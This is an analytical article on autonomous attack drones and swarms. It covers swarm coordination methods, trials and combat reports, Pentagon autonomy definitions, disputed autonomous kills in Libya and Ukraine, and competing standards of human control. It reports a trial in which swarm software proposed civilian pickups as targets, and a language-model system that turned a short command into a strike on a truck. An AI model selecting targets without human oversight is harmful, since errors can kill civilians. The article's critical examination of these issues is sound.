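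Dividing areas among drones gets harder as the group grows. Ten drones can divide ten areas, one each, in 3,628,800 ways. Standard algorithms can find the best division without checking them all, but they need the flying time from each drone to each area, and they have to start again whenever a target moves or a drone crashes.

If a jammer cuts the link before the drones have exchanged anything, each one has only its own flying times and goes to the nearest area. Both search A, and neither searches B. Neither drone has malfunctioned, and each made a reasonable choice given the information it had.

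Before take-off, the crew could load a fallback rule that sends drone 1 to B if the link fails. That gives the best division again, as long as drone 1 is still flying. If it has crashed, no drone searches B, and drone 2 cannot detect the crash, because a jammed drone would be just as silent.

Like jamming, tall buildings can cause such failures by blocking signals. In *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits*, Yang, Du and colleagues study drones that try to surround a fleeing target in a city, where blocked signals make their joint strategy less efficient.

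### Training together, acting apart

Developers can also prepare drones for a broken link during training. In a method called *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the training software uses information about the whole group, but each drone learns to act on its own observations, plus any messages that reach it. The method usually relies on reinforcement learning, with one score for the whole team. It involves two functions:

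$$\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

The first is the policy of drone $i$, which gives the probability of each action $a_i$ when the drone observes $o_i$. The second, called the critic, estimates the team's expected return from the full state of the simulation, $s$, and the actions of all $n$ drones. The critic is needed only to train the policies, so developers load only the policies onto the drones.

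The critic helps because a team score alone does not show which drone made the mistake. In the search example, suppose the team loses a point for every minute until drones reach both areas, and loses 20 points if they miss one. Both drones go to A and score −20. The critic can estimate that the score would have been −3 if drone 1 had gone to B instead, and −9 if drone 2 had. Training therefore pushes both drones towards B, but drone 1 more strongly. Once drone 1 usually goes to B, the team does better when drone 2 goes to A, and training settles on the best division.

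A useful simulator varies the flying times between runs, so the drones need to learn a rule that works in many layouts. They might learn to pick the farther area when it is only slightly farther, and the nearer one otherwise. With the times in the table, this rule sends drone 1 to B and drone 2 to A without any messages between them. But if both drones were 2 minutes from A and 3 from B, both would go to B. A learned rule can make a good division likely, but can't guarantee one when the drones lack the information to tell their situations apart.

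### HG-STR, a simulated swarm under jamming

A Chinese system, HG-STR (Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning), addresses the same problem with more drones and moving targets. In *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) present it as a way to keep a swarm working when jamming splits its radio network into fragments. Most of the team, including Zhang, work at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an.

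Each drone builds a graph, a set of linked points, with itself at the centre. The other points represent other drones, targets and areas to search. The graph can grow or shrink as drones crash and new targets appear, whereas an ordinary neural network needs a fixed number of inputs. The drone's network learns how much weight to give each kind of link. A memory component keeps a running summary of earlier observations, so a drone that loses sight of a target does not immediately change its plan. Another component learns which messages from other drones to prioritise. The policy then picks a target or an area and decides how much of the drone's resources to commit.

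According to a press report, IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, ten simulated drones found and destroyed every target in an area 100 km by 100 km, and each decision took 6.6 milliseconds. The area comes to 1,000 square kilometres per drone, so the drones would often have been far apart.

The paper's abstract gives a lower success rate of 94% when the drones' radio range was extremely short, so the 100% figure probably belongs to easier conditions. The abstract also says the drones completed 37.14% more tasks than conventional rule-based methods did, which could mean a relative increase (from 70% to 96%, for example) or a gain of 37 percentage points. HG-STR made decisions in milliseconds, while software that calculates the best plan for the whole group took seconds.

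DroneXL (2026) advises heavy scepticism about the 100% figure but says the method deserves attention, which seems fair. Neither the abstract nor IBTimes UK states how many targets there were or whether they shot back. The simulation also supplied a figure for how much more damage would destroy each target. A real drone would have to judge that from a camera image, and at Borysivka even people watching the footage could not tell what the strike had done inside the building.

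The simulated drones decided where to search, which target to attack and how many resources to use on it. People supplied only the objective, and the published descriptions include no step where an operator approves a target.

### Swarmer in Ukraine

The best-known combat use involves much smaller groups and leaves more to people. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported in September that Ukrainian troops were attacking Russian positions with drones coordinated by software from Swarmer, a company with Ukrainian roots that has since listed in New York. One officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times over the previous year. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that most missions used three drones and the largest used eight, and that the company had tested the software with 25.

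*Drone Swarms Go to War*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, describes a typical group as one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which can carry up to 25 small bombs each. A planner, a navigator and an operator run the mission. The operator sets the zone, marks targets in the reconnaissance drone's video, orders the strike and can call it off. The software then selects which bomber attacks and when, based on each one's distance from the target and its remaining battery and bombs. The drones keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

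People chose the targets and authorised the attack, and the drones chose the timing, the order and the number of bombs. One human decision can therefore cover several explosions. To avoid interference, the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, so an order to stop could arrive almost a minute late.

The swarm can make up for the loss of a drone, at least in part. Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets* reports that one drone can take over the role of another that fails or loses power. However, the swarm cannot take evasive action under fire, and early on the drones sent each other so much data that they overloaded their network.

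Swarmer's own figures make its software sound far more widespread. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, put the total at more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Alex Fink is Swarmer's president and runs its American business. The total covers missions that the software "supported", which may include missions where drones did not divide the work among themselves. Swarmer (2026) reported revenue of only $25,554 for the third quarter, down from $35,771 a year earlier. The company may have supplied its software to Ukrainian units cheaply or free, so low revenue doesn't disprove the mission count, but it isn't evidence that armies are buying swarms in bulk.

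### The British trial in Wales

On 28 April 2026, a group of companies and a university flew eight quadcopters near Usk in southeast Wales for Britain's defence ministry. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) describes the demonstration, which Applied Intuition UK led under a contract from the ministry's research laboratory. Operators directed the swarm from a shipping container, set 80 km behind the front line in the scenario, and from a vehicle much closer to it.

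The drones took off by themselves, according to izvestia.kiev.ua, which summarises a report in The Telegraph. Two flew ahead and scanned the ground, while the other six tracked targets representing an armoured column. After an operator gave permission to attack, the swarm carried out a simulated bombing.

Each of the eight drones also had a human pilot standing by. The company said the pilots were a safety requirement for the demonstration that a real operation would not need, and that a swarm should be able to include any number of drones. A demonstration with eight drones and eight pilots cannot establish either claim, although the team had made more than 200 test flights beforehand. As far as the published accounts show, the targets were not trying to hide, jam the drones or shoot them down.

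### Auterion's tests

Auterion, an American company that makes software for drones, has several times demonstrated a group of attack drones with one operator. It used at least 20 drones in an army exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Janes that the design could support hundreds, but he was not reporting a test result.

In January 2026, Auterion moved to live explosives in a test at Camp Blanding in Florida. One operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to Auterion (2026). The targets were inflatable tanks. Army Recognition reports that the operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and terminal guidance. Swarmer's drones had by then been in combat for about a year, though Auterion called the test a global first.

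Bloomberg described a five-drone demonstration on a Maryland farm in August 2026, which InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) recounts in Ukrainian. The small quadcopters rose from a cornfield and formed a V. Their target was a working British tank from the Cold War, which Meier had bought online for a little over $100,000. On a handheld screen, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera view, selected five patches of the tank and pressed a single button. The drones then flew 200 metres by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives, and one of them caught fire.

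Here the operator chose the tank and even the five points of impact. The drones kept formation, avoided each other and steered themselves onto the patches. It showed how one person can launch a coordinated attack, but it did not show drones searching for targets, dividing them among themselves or reorganising after a loss. In the terms of Tollast's commentary, it was closer to one operator directing several platforms than to a collectively intelligent swarm.

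Meier told Bloomberg that when AI finds and chooses a target, a human commander currently always checks it before letting a drone strike. He added that the technology can already carry out the whole process without a person.

### The case that large swarms remain unproven

Veselov's main objection is scale. He accepts that Swarmer's drones show elements of real swarm behaviour, but says coordinating three, eight or even 25 drones is far from running hundreds across a large battlefield. He says Russia has mass and Ukraine has coordination, but neither has much of both. Tollast agrees that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

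Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, Tollast recalls, and a year later the American military demonstrated a group of 100. Getting many drones into the air is not the main obstacle, but communication gets harder as the group grows. If every drone sends an update to every other, three drones need 6 messages per round, 25 need 600, and the 690 that Swarmer's software can supposedly manage would need 475,410. Designers can avoid this by letting drones communicate only with their neighbours, but each drone has less information as a result, and the problem of the two-drone search returns.

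The Pentagon has also found problems in its own tests. Its Swarm Forge competition invited 27 companies, including Auterion, to develop autonomous swarms. An official told Bloomberg that no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon needed. In a trial in June 2026, some drones proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. Human commanders rejected the targets. The official suspected the software had reverted to earlier training on white Toyota pickups in a desert. Drones in a swarm often run the same software, so an error like this can affect many of them at once.

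Some evidence does suggest that swarms have been used in combat. Zak Kallenborn, a drone-warfare researcher at King's College London, told the Journal in 2025 that swarms had been "more prophecy than reality" until Ukraine began using Swarmer's software. Israel reported a swarm strike in Gaza as early as 2021, according to SAN. Russia's V2Us may be another case, although David Hambling, a writer on drone technology, told Forces News in 2025 that he had seen no solid evidence of Russian swarms. Each of these cases involves small groups, uncertain evidence or both.

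Tollast also warns that the lack of large swarms in Ukraine does not prove they have no value. One operator with good planning software could send dozens of long-range drones along varied routes, which would help an army even if the drones never communicated with each other.

The latest news from Ukraine does not overturn the sceptics' case. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported in October that dozens of Ukrainian units were using a drone with terminal guidance for the last 500 metres, which is autonomy for a single aircraft. Meier says drones with Auterion's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, a figure the Ukrainian military would not comment on, but those drones attack one at a time. Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 6 November that it was expanding group control at the front, but the groups it described were carrying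 cargo.

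## What it means for a drone to fire independently

In everyday usage, "autonomous" covers attacks that may have little in common. Auterion's Lorenz Meier uses the word for 6,000 strikes. It also covers the explosion at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where, according to Ukrainian investigators, software rather than a commander chose the target.

Saying that a drone fires independently can mean that it is able to select and engage a target without a person, that it is permitted to, or that it has done so. Each claim needs different evidence. A test on an empty range can show what a drone is capable of. Permission depends on orders and rules, which an army can change without modifying the drone. Whether software has chosen and killed someone is the hardest to establish, because an investigator has to reconstruct the attack, including what the crew did not do.

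### The American definitions

Public debate borrows much of its vocabulary from the Pentagon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines three categories:

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | A weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon system "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
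| Semi-autonomous | A weapon that, after activation, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected |

Operator-supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. Their operator is on the loop, but the software still picks the target, so supervision alone does not make a weapon semi-autonomous.

Whether a drone fires independently depends largely on what counts as selecting a target. The Pentagon defines it as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Under this definition, software that draws a box round a tank and labels it has identified the tank but not selected it, because a person or a machine still has to decide to attack it.

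A specific group has to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft. A general class or type of target does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. A drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks four tanks that a commander has picked out on a bridge, but autonomous if the commander sends it to attack any tank of that model in the valley. This definition is stricter than the common usage, in which a weapon is semi-autonomous even if a person has chosen only the kind of target.

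Within those limits, a semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, track them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Swarmer's bombers, which coordinate with each other to set which one attacks and when, would count as semi-autonomous as long as the operator has marked the targets.

The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two and found the definition of an autonomous weapon system almost unchanged. The Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator", but this has little effect because the directive defines an operator as a person.

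### Where the categories blur

A weapon is autonomous if it can select targets and semi-autonomous if somebody intends to use it only against targets a person has selected, so a single drone can be both.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Anduril's software lets the drone recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. The Altius is plausibly autonomous judging by its abilities, operator-supervised judging by its marketing, and semi-autonomous judging by its reported use.

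Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. This fits how armies behave, but it means that an order or a software setting can change a drone's category without outsiders being able to tell. The Pentagon partly addresses this by requiring the same senior approval for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as for purely autonomous ones. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons still depends on whether anyone intends the weapon to work autonomously, so a weapon may avoid this approval if nobody plans to use its autonomous ability.

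Whether some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous also depends on their users' intentions. A missile that locks on only after launch may hit whatever is in its seeker's view when it locks on. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in view. That is easy over open sea with one warship in range, but in a crowded strait the same missile might lock onto a ferry.

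In another of Just Security's examples, a reconnaissance drone spots a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. A tank averaging 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so when the swarm takes off, the tanks could already be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks.

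The commander's selection would still hold if the drones could recognise those particular tanks, but a network that has learned only to label tanks cannot tell them from others. In practice the drones would be searching for a type of target, and the attack would have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous during the flight. Just Security leaves the question open and calls on the Pentagon to specify how narrowly a target group must be defined.

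Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande take up a different problem in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, also published in July 2026. People usually apply the definition to the thing that explodes. But a command program could combine reports from hundreds of sensors, pick 20 vehicles and send the coordinates of each to a different simple drone. Neither a person nor the drones would have selected the targets, since each drone only flies to the point it received. If only the drones count as weapons, an army could avoid the label "autonomous" by moving the choice from the drone to a server.

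Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon's test has always been about the human role in targeting, whatever the system consists of, so software that selects targets and commands weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system. This seems right for a case like the command program. But they also want the directive to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader, and could include a program that sorts photographs for analysts who choose every target themselves.

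The change may also be smaller than they suggest. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes a weapon's related equipment, so the directive may already cover software tied to particular drones. Just Security favors tightening the definitions over rewriting them, though it too finds it unclear where AI agents that plan attacks and propose them to commanders would fit.

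Both proposals respond to a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published the update.

### A target chosen before the link fails

The Bumblebee that hit the warehouse at Borysivka is the easiest case to classify. Engineers at the venture of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that makes the drone told Ukrainians that a person must designate the target before it attacks. DroneXL (2026) reports this in its summary of C.J. Chivers's 18-month investigation into Ukraine's AI drones, which The New York Times Magazine published in December 2025.

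According to a sales pamphlet that Chivers obtained, the software highlights soldiers, bunkers and vehicles in the video before pilots spot them. That can influence a pilot's choice of target, but the pilot still makes it, and the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows this kind of highlighting. The pilot can presumably call off the attack while the link works. Once the link is lost, the drone carries on towards the target the pilot chose.

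The evidence for this is fairly good. By spring 2025, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights. In April, two of them attacked a Russian armoured vehicle with anti-drone protection. The vehicle kept moving after the first hit and stopped after the second. The advertised rate of over 70% direct hits is weaker evidence because it comes from the pamphlet.

Russian specialists who examined a downed Bumblebee reported that it could fly complex routes without a navigation system or a pilot, but this does not mean that it chooses its own targets. Manufacturers' claims of autonomy are also sometimes unclear about who chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the Russian developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, say it strikes autonomously, although operators choose its target first.

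Chivers also reported on quadcopters that come much closer to full autonomy. The Ukrainian company X-Drone has developed drones that can attack soldiers with or without a person in the loop. While the link works, a remote pilot can abort an attack the software selected. If the link fails mid-flight, for example because of Russian jamming, the drones could hunt without supervision, though Chivers found it unclear whether this has happened yet.

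In its 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous drone would not start selecting new targets after losing its link. The 2023 version no longer states this rule, so designers have to infer it from the definitions. The omission may matter little, since a drone designed to select new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and would need senior approval anyway.

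### Targets that match a description

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the early 1990s, searches for the signals of enemy radars and dives onto one. The crew decides where to send it and which kinds of signal it looks for, but the weapon selects which radar to attack. With the original design, the crew cannot intervene after launch.

Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and the qualification is fair. Enemy radars in a given area are a class of target, which suggests the weapon is autonomous. But a crew that sent a Harpy after one known radar could reasonably say they had selected an individual target.

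The Harpy needs little intelligence because it only compares radio signals with a stored description. Its design is well known, so it is strong evidence that machines could select and engage targets three decades ago, but much weaker evidence of whether a crew had already picked any given radar as a target.

Scout AI, an American start-up, has used far more sophisticated software but may have left the machine less to decide. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a closed test in central California. Someone entered a command into the company's system, Fury Orchestrator. An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth the size on a ground vehicle and on drones. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, and one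 of them exploded against an unarmed truck, all without anyone intervening in real time.

The system's classification depends on how the command was worded. If it amounted to "destroy the truck by the north fence", a person had selected the target and the system was semi-autonomous, however many models it used to carry out the order. If it amounted to "destroy any vehicles you find", the models selected the target. With one truck on the range, both commands could have led to the same explosion, so a description of the explosion is not enough to classify the system.

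The test shows that language models can turn a short instruction into a physical attack. But Scout AI ran the demonstration itself, against a target that could not fight back, and expects to need at least another year of development before the system is ready. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the United States needs to develop military uses of AI to stay competitive. He also warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably, when civilian versions sometimes fail at tasks as simple as online shopping.

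A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 is easier to classify. BAE Systems Bofors supplied a low-cost loitering munition from its Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, and the start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds and located possible targets. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

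People had set the mission's parameters, which called for an attack on an armoured engineering vehicle. The drone also relied on a map drawn by a human (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). The remaining choice was made by onboard logic, which Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes as selecting targets based on mission requirements. If two engineering vehicles had been in the search area, the software would have had to choose between them. The drone was autonomous in the Pentagon's terms because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group.

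The test was also operator-supervised. Amir reports that a pilot stood by with a working link to the drone throughout, and so could have stopped the attack until the end. The drone did not need the link to complete its mission, as Scaleout's supporters can point out, but the test still did not involve the situation that worries critics most, in which the software makes a mistake and nobody can intervene.

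Tom's Hardware reports that, in a separate strike demonstration in the Swedish snow, Scaleout ran a small image-recognition model on a board that hobbyists can buy. Scaleout says the model processed 30 pictures a second while the drone flew at about 20 metres a second, so the drone moved roughly 67 centimetres between pictures.

The main evidence for the ALMA strike is a video that Scaleout made. According to Amir, BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike. There has been no official procurement order and no use in combat. Even so, the test is better documented than either of the combat cases below, because the two companies' part in it is public, the procedure is clear and the software's role is reasonably well described.

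### Two disputed attacks on soldiers

A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described possible uses of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. Forces on the Libyan government's side used the drone in 2020 against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The drones reportedly attacked without a data connection to their operators, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. STM disputes this and, according to Just Security, says a human operator is meant to perform the Kargu-2's precision strikes in full.

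The missing data connection does not settle whether the drones chose their own targets, because a Bumblebee can also hit its target without one. The operators in Libya might have marked a lorry on a screen and left the last stretch to terminal guidance, or they might have sent the drones off to find lorries by themselves. Either kind of attack could destroy a lorry without a data connection. To distinguish them, an investigator would need to know what the operators did before the connection ended, and the public evidence does not establish that. STM's denial doesn't establish it either, since soldiers in a war do not always follow the manufacturer's intended procedure.

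The claim about Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, goes further, because its source says outright that nobody chose the individual targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about the attack at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, and the magazine published his account on 10 June 2026. According to SOFX's summary of that account, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software identified and attacked targets.

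People chose the place and time of the attack, but not which person or vehicle to hit, or even which type of vehicle. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were to destroy anything in the area. Once they had switched modes, nobody could call them back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all" and no video.

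As a result, no recording of the attack exists. Piloted drones flew over the area later and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He was not present at the test. Later news articles about it all rely on his remarks, so they don't independently confirm it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because its official position is that it does not field such weapons.

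The account has some gaps. Two soldiers and a truck are few targets for ten drones, so several drones must have hit the same thing, missed or found nothing. Artillery and piloted drones also kill soldiers near a front line, and later overhead footage may not show which weapon was responsible. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test around mid-2024, and SOFX puts it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Russia was the side attacking Chasiv Yar in mid-2024.

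Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject. Small Wars Journal reports that he believes Ukraine should change its rules against fully autonomous targeting, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step.

On the other hand, the test is technically plausible. Target tracking was still unreliable in 2024, but a drone that attacks everything it detects does not have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, or a soldier from a civilian. It would also be odd for someone at an event hosted by Ukraine's embassy to invent a story that contradicts Ukraine's stated policy. A test of this kind probably took place, but its results remain very uncertain.

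One academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown the military advantage of keeping humans in the loop. If the academic inferred this from Ukraine's decision not to repeat the test, the rules against such attacks would explain that decision just as well.

### Capability, permission and use

The six cases differ both in how much they left to software and in how well anyone can verify it.

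| Case | Who chose the target | Last chance to intervene | US category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee, Ukraine | The pilot | When the link failed, or at impact | Semi-autonomous | Good on its use in combat; the hit rate is the maker's |
| Harpy, Israel | The weapon, within a class of radars | Launch | Arguably autonomous | Strong on its design, weak on particular attacks |
| Scout AI, California | Depends on the command | Unclear after the command | Depends on the command | The company's own closed test on an unarmed truck |
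| ALMA, Sweden, 2026 | Software, within limits that people had set | Until the strike | Operator-supervised autonomous | A company video; no combat use |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | A UN report, which the maker disputes |
| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Software, from anything in an area | Before the switch to "Terminator mode" | Autonomous | One manufacturer's second-hand account; no recording |

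A machine can select and engage a target without a person, as the Harpy could in the 1990s, and the ALMA test shows that a cheap drone can now do it with a camera. Neither example shows how often such a drone would choose the right target when civilians, damaged vehicles and decoys are present.

Whether a drone may fire independently depends on who owns it. The United States has an approval procedure but no general ban. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, Horowitz, who then ran the office responsible, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates a possible need for "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does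 not autonomously select or strike targets. That assurance covers only AI, and some autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy, work without it.

Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. But Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, either the existing rules have already allowed at least one exception or someone ignored them.

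A drone has probably selected and killed people without human intervention, but no public case proves it. Even specialists describe the situation inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "end-to-end" autonomy requires more than selecting and engaging a target. Their description of it does include other tasks, such as planning a route and deciding how to strike.

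The best evidence so far comes from Zaporizhzhia, where Ukrainian investigators say they could read the code on the drone's computer. The only evidence from Chasiv Yar is Kokhanovskyy's account. Code can show which objects the software had learned to attack, but not necessarily which one it selected on a particular flight. Small Wars Journal points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators will therefore often depend on the wreckage, and the drone's warhead destroys much of it.

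## What human control requires

When a drone attacks without a data link, investigators have little to examine and nobody can call it off. Whether that is acceptable depends on when a person must exercise control. Some governments think a well-informed decision to launch can be enough. Many campaigners want a person to be able to intervene until the strike, or even to approve each strike.

People often describe human control of a weapon by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve an attack before the drone fires, while a person on the loop can only veto it. The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing, because the drone that needs approval then holds its fire and the other goes ahead. A person who can neither approve nor stop an attack once the weapon is active is out of the loop. The arrangement can change during a flight. If jamming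 cuts the link to an X-Drone quadcopter and it keeps hunting for targets, its pilot goes from on the loop to out of it.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) suggests dropping this vocabulary, arguing that it implies constant supervision, which even ordinary weapons lack. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, for instance, but it has already decided where the shell will land, whereas an autonomous drone still has to choose a target after launch. Human control therefore depends on how much remains undecided after the last human decision.

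### Three standards

The American standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz explains it as an informed human decision before anyone uses force. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic if more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can handle, and the decision to switch is the human judgment. Horowitz also imagines a missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft after launch, when nobody can overrule it. In his view that meets the standard too, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator fired the missile.

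Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani interpret the standard more strictly in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), writing that commanders and operators must be able to override a system when necessary. Horowitz's missile would not allow this. His reading fits the directive better, because the directive has a separate category for operator-supervised weapons, which would be pointless if every autonomous weapon had to allow intervention.

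Campaigners and many states prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but they use it in stronger and weaker senses. A key component, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), is that users understand how a weapon works. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some participants at a January 2026 consultation wanted people always to retain judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions, chiefly selecting and engaging targets. Taken strictly, this position would require a person in the loop for every attack.

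That September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch made a looser request in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urging states to keep limits on the type of target, time, space and number of engagements, along with the ability to deactivate the weapon. A limit on the number of engagements makes most sense for a weapon that carries out some of them without human approval.

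The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" comes from drafts that states discussed in Geneva. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, lists measures that go with it. A person should assess the legal obligations, and the people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly on its own, including through machine learning during the mission. Users should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" have it destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" means that a drone with no radio could meet this last measure if it had a timer that destroyed or disabled it.

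| Standard | Before launch | During flight | At the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | A commander makes an informed decision to use force | No fixed requirement | No separate approval |
| Meaningful human control (campaigners and many states) | Users understand the weapon and restrict what, where and when it can attack | A person can intervene | In the strict sense, a person approves each attack; in the looser one, earlier limits can be enough |
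| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (Geneva draft) | A person assesses legality and limits targets, area, duration and number of attacks | The weapon cannot significantly rewrite its mission, and people can deactivate it or it disables itself | Depends on the context |

In March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September states adopted the phrase "control and human judgement", in which "human" applies only to judgement. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate said the new word order was appealing because the old one could suggest continuing human control over a weapon in operation, while people could also exercise judgement by designing the system, planning the mission or deciding to activate the weapon.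 According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it did not read the phrase as requiring constant direct control.

The final text also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). These omissions may matter more than the word order, because a commander who exercises control only before launch has to rely on a prediction of what the weapon will do.

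### The argument for approving every strike

The case for keeping a person in the loop has four steps:

1. A drone should attack only if a person has judged that particular attack and approved it.
2. Judging an attack requires understanding what the target is and what else the strike would hit.
3. Understanding requires information and time.
4. Without both, approval is a formality, because the operator would give the same answer whatever was on the screen.

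An army should therefore use such drones only where operators have enough time and information to refuse a strike. The last three steps of this argument are hard to dispute, but they count against hurried approval as much as against no approval. The requirement that operators approve every strike depends on the first step, which defenders of earlier control reject.

Human approval sometimes stops mistakes. In the Pentagon's trial of June 2026, commanders rejected civilian pickups as targets, so they evidently had enough information to recognise the error. A person who sees only a box marked "military vehicle, 91%" may not have enough information to recognise such an error.

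A system can also leave out information without the operator knowing. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from giving too much weight to a machine's recommendation, where the commander can at least see the alternatives. If software ranks 40 vehicles and displays five, an operator who carefully checks those five will not learn that the sixth was the best target, or that most of the other 35 were civilian traffic.

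### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq, although people were responsible for operating it. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men aboard.

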